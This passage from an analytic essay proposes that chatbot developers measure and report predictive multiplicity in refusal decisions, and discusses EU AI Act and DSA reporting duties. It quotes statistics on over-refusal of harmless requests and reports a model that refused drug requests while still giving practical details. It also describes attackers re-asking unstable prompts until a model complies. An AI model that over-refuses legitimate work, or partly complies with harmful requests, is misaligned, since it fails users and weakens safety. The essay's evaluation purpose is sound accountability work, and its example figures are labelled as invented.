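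A conflict ratio is also only an indirect measure of accuracy. In the Brazilian covid-19 study, the patients whom all five models got wrong would each have a conflict ratio of zero. The ratio depends on the type of model too, so the same applicant could have a high ratio among decision trees and a low one among neural networks. Frohnapfel and colleagues say users should interpret it relative to the type of model chosen.

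Technical standards may determine in practice whether providers report predictive multiplicity. A provider that follows the Act's harmonised standards is presumed to comply with the requirements those standards cover. If the standards require only overall and group accuracy figures, few providers will have a legal reason to report conflict ratios. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, lists one published standard, on quality management. The others were still in development.

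### Later dates, and the gap for chatbots

The rules for high-risk systems have not yet taken effect. When Frohnapfel and colleagues wrote, most were due to apply from August 2026 or August 2027, and the legislature was still considering a proposal to delay them. That proposal, the Digital Omnibus on AI, is now law. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), dated 8 July 2026, cites the late standards as one reason for the delay. It entered into force on 27 July, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

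The law firm Cuatrecasas gives the new dates in its summary, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those for hiring, must comply from 2 December 2027, and high-risk AI built into regulated products must comply from 2 August 2028.

Even then, Articles 11, 13 and 15 will not directly cover an ordinary chatbot's refusals. The Act has a separate chapter, with different duties, for general-purpose AI models, which include large language models. If a company builds a hiring tool on a language model, the high-risk rules will apply to that tool. But the listed high-risk uses do not include a general chatbot refusing to answer a nurse's question about overdoses, or content moderation.

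Standards for general-purpose models are further away. The European Parliament notes that by October 2026 the Commission had not asked for any and had directed developers to a voluntary code of practice.

### Error rates under the Digital Services Act

Content moderation falls under another European law, the Digital Services Act. Article 15 requires online services other than the smallest to publish a report on their moderation at least once a year. If they use automated tools, the report must include indicators of the tools' accuracy and possible rate of error. The largest platforms must report every six months and break down the accuracy figures by official EU language.

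These figures help readers judge how many mistakes a platform makes, but a platform could switch to an equally accurate filter that changes thousands of decisions and still publish the same error rate. A single error rate also means little without a description of the test. For example, Gomez and colleagues' first reference model was wrong more than twice as often on DynaHate as on ToxiGen.

The Act gives individual users some protection that does not depend on these statistics. A platform must normally give reasons for removing a post, and it cannot leave the decision on an appeal entirely to software. If a filter removes a post, its author can therefore get a person to review it, but won't learn whether most equally good filters would have allowed it.

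The reporting duty fits chatbots poorly because it concerns how online services treat their users' content, whereas a chatbot's refusal is a decision about what the company's own model will write.

### The case for treating multiplicity like test error

Marx and colleagues proposed that developers measure and report predictive multiplicity as they do test error. They argue that the people affected by a model, and those deciding whether to use it, need this information to challenge the choice of model. If competing models give conflicting predictions about whether a defendant will reoffend, a court might ignore the prediction for that defendant or decide not to use the model at all.

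In their second example, a lender may tell a rejected applicant that a higher income would have led to approval, while an equally good model would have supported a different explanation. With evidence that such models exist, the applicant and the lender would know not to treat the first explanation as the real reason.

For chatbots, reporting predictive multiplicity would most clearly help in judging whether a new model or training method is really better. Fable 5.1's harmless response rate through the API was 1.67 percentage points lower than Opus 5's. López-Ávila and colleagues found that changing only the post-training seed could shift the rate of unsafe answers by up to 2.3 points, although in a much smaller model. Anthropic traced most of the drop to prompts about illegal drugs, where Fable 5.1 tended to refuse the explicit request and then give related practical details. This makes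 measurement error less likely, but a different seed might have produced less of that behaviour. Results from a few seeds would show whether a difference of 1.67 points is unusual.

Reporting could also help locate a fault in the safety policy. If retrained copies disagree on requests about self-defence but agree on almost everything else, the developer has reason to check how its policy covers self-defence. An average over-refusal rate would not reveal this pattern.

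Predictive multiplicity is harder for outsiders to verify than test error. Anyone with access to a released model can check its error rate on a public test, but nobody outside the company can check how often it conflicts with copies that were never released. Readers would have to trust the developer's figures unless an auditor had access to those copies.

### Cost, tolerance and flattering settings

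The most obvious objection is that measuring predictive multiplicity takes too much computing power. Chang and colleagues found that most of the variation in which requests a model refuses came from the pretraining run, which also takes the most computing power to repeat. Suppose post-training takes 5% of the computing power needed to build a model. Four extra post-training runs would add 20% to the total, while four complete extra runs would add 400%. No developer is likely to accept a 400% increase just to report one more result in a system card.

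Testing the copies is much cheaper. A developer that sent 3,000 prompts to each of five copies ten times would collect 150,000 answers, about twice the number in Larsen's single-author study.

A second objection is that there is no obvious single number to report, because the result depends on the measure, the tolerance and the models sampled. For the ToxiGen copies, a developer could honestly report either 8.3% or 34.2%.

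This is a good reason to reject a single headline number, but developers can still report multiplicity in more detail. With only five copies, a developer can list each copy's error rates and the conflicts between every pair. Readers can leave out any copy they think is too inaccurate to count, so nobody has to agree on a tolerance in advance. Test error also depends on choices such as which prompts to include and how strictly to grade the answers. Anthropic, for example, deliberately grades its harmful-request test conservatively, and flags many answers that discourage drug use but contain practical details.

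The more serious worry is that a developer could choose settings that make its model look consistent. It could test with requests that are easy for every copy, compare two copies instead of ten, or lower the temperature. It could also train the model to refuse more.

Some of these tricks are easy to expose. If a developer reports over-refusal and harmful compliance next to the conflict rates, readers can see whether a model became consistent by refusing more. Preventing other tricks requires the developer to set rules in advance. It could publish the number of copies, the temperature and the method for choosing prompts before post-training starts, then report every run, including failures. An outside tester could supply some of the prompts so the developer couldn't train on them.

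Developers also have a legitimate reason to train several copies and release the one that scores best. The released copy's score is then a poor guide to what the training method normally produces, and part of its lead over the others may be luck on the test used to select it. The developer should therefore test the chosen copy again on new prompts and report the scores of the copies it rejected.

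### Publishing unstable prompts

If a developer published a list of harmful requests that its chatbot sometimes answers, attackers would know which ones to repeat without trial and error.

The risk that reporting helps attackers depends on the source of the instability. If a single released model refuses a request 90% of the time, an attacker who knows this can keep asking until it answers. If the released model always refuses and an unreleased copy always answers, the attacker gains little from knowing this, because only the released model is available. The attacker might infer from the disagreement that a slightly different wording would work, but that is a much weaker clue.

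Developers can avoid most of the problem by publishing rates for broad categories and keeping the harmful prompts private. Anthropic already does something similar. It reports that Fable 5.1 did worse on illegal drugs and was somewhat more willing to adopt an extremist persona for a supposed academic exercise. Auditors could see the full list of prompts under a confidentiality agreement.

If a chatbot refuses a harmless question, such as how to kill a Python process, on one attempt in four, publishing the question helps honest users and other researchers. A developer would still need to check such questions before publishing them, because a few harmless-looking prompts might reveal where a filter starts refusing requests on a dangerous subject.

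### What cheaper tests miss

A developer that cannot afford repeated pretraining has several cheaper options. They measure different things, and only the first produces separately trained copies.

| Test | What it can show | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| New post-training seeds | Whether the last stages of training would produce the same refusals again | Differences caused by pretraining, probably the larger part |
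| Checkpoints from one run | Which decisions are still changing late in training | What a separate run would do; early checkpoints may also be worse models |
| Repeated samples | How often users get a different decision by asking again | Any difference between trained models |
| Changes between versions | Which decisions users will notice changing after an update | Whether chance or a deliberate change caused them |

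Of these, rerunning post-training with new seeds is the best way to measure predictive multiplicity. If large models behave like the small ones that Chang and colleagues tested, the resulting conflict rate will be well below the rate from repeating the whole process, so a developer should present it as a likely minimum.

Developers can obtain checkpoints with almost no extra work, because they save them anyway. The Fable 5.1 card mentions snapshots taken at various points during training, although its refusal results use only the last one. Two late checkpoints share nearly all of their training, so they will usually agree more often than two separate runs would. Earlier checkpoints may disagree more often merely because the model had not yet learned the safety policy. Comparing checkpoints is therefore better for finding unsettled requests than for estimating how many there are.

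A developer that trains new copies of a model still needs to sample each copy repeatedly. If a model refuses a request half the time, single answers from two identical copies will conflict half the time. A tester can reduce this problem by comparing the most common decision among ten answers from each copy. Testing one copy twice in the same way then shows how much apparent conflict comes from sampling alone.

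To compare two versions of a model, developers must test both on the same prompts and grade them by the same rules. Figures from two system cards may not meet this standard. Anthropic notes that results for its earlier models differ from those in previous cards because it routinely updates its tests. Small tests are also a problem because their margins of error are wide. In long simulated conversations about suicide and self-harm, Fable 5.1 responded appropriately 60% of the time through the API and its predecessor Mythos 5 did so 54% of the time, both with a margin of ± 14 points. A real change of several points could easily go unnoticed.

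Developers could also repeat the whole process on much smaller models. This would include the effect of pretraining, but nobody yet knows how to use the result to estimate the figure for a leading chatbot.

Developers could report how results vary across post-training seeds, repeated samples and model versions, which would give readers most of what is feasible to measure. They would have to automate the tests if new versions continue to appear every few months.

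### An example of a short report

**The figures in this example are invented.** They describe an imaginary chatbot whose developer ran post-training five times from the same pretrained model, changing only the seed. The developer gave each copy 2,000 harmless borderline requests and 1,000 harmful ones, ten times each, at the temperature that users get. A copy's decision on a request was the one it made most often in those ten tries. Partial help counted as an answer if it included what the user had asked for.

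Before training, the developer decided to compare only copies within one percentage point of the released model on over-refusal and within half a point on harmful compliance. Four copies qualified, including the released one.

| Invented result | Harmless requests | Harmful requests |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions by the released model | 5.0% refused | 1.2% answered |
| Range across the four copies | 4.6% to 5.8% refused | 1.0% to 1.5% answered |
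| Average conflict between two copies | 3.0% | 0.8% |
| Conflict when the released model is tested twice | 0.9% | 0.2% |
| Requests on which at least two of the four copies conflict | 5.6% | 1.5% |
| Requests on which the copies split two against two | 1.2% | 0.3% |
| Requests with mixed decisions among the released model's ten answers | 8.4% | 2.6% |
| Decisions that got worse since the previous version | 3.1% newly refused | 0.4% newly answered |
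| Decisions that improved since the previous version | 4.3% newly answered | 0.9% newly refused |

The imaginary developer adds these notes, also with invented figures:

- **Excluded copy:** The fifth copy refused 7.9% of the harmless requests. Including it would raise the share of harmless requests with at least one conflict from 5.6% to 7.7%.
- **Labels:** A judge model labelled the answers and matched the agreed label of two human reviewers on 97% of a random sample of 500.
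- **Policy:** Three readers checked the 112 harmless requests on which the copies conflicted, without seeing the answers. For 31 of them, they disagreed about what the safety policy required.
- **Filters:** The tests included the production filter, which was the same for every copy and caused 0.6 percentage points of the released model's 5.0% over-refusal rate.
- **Publication:** The harmless requests are public. An outside auditor has the harmful ones.
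- **Not measured:** All five copies share one pretraining run, so a new run would probably produce more conflicts than the table shows.
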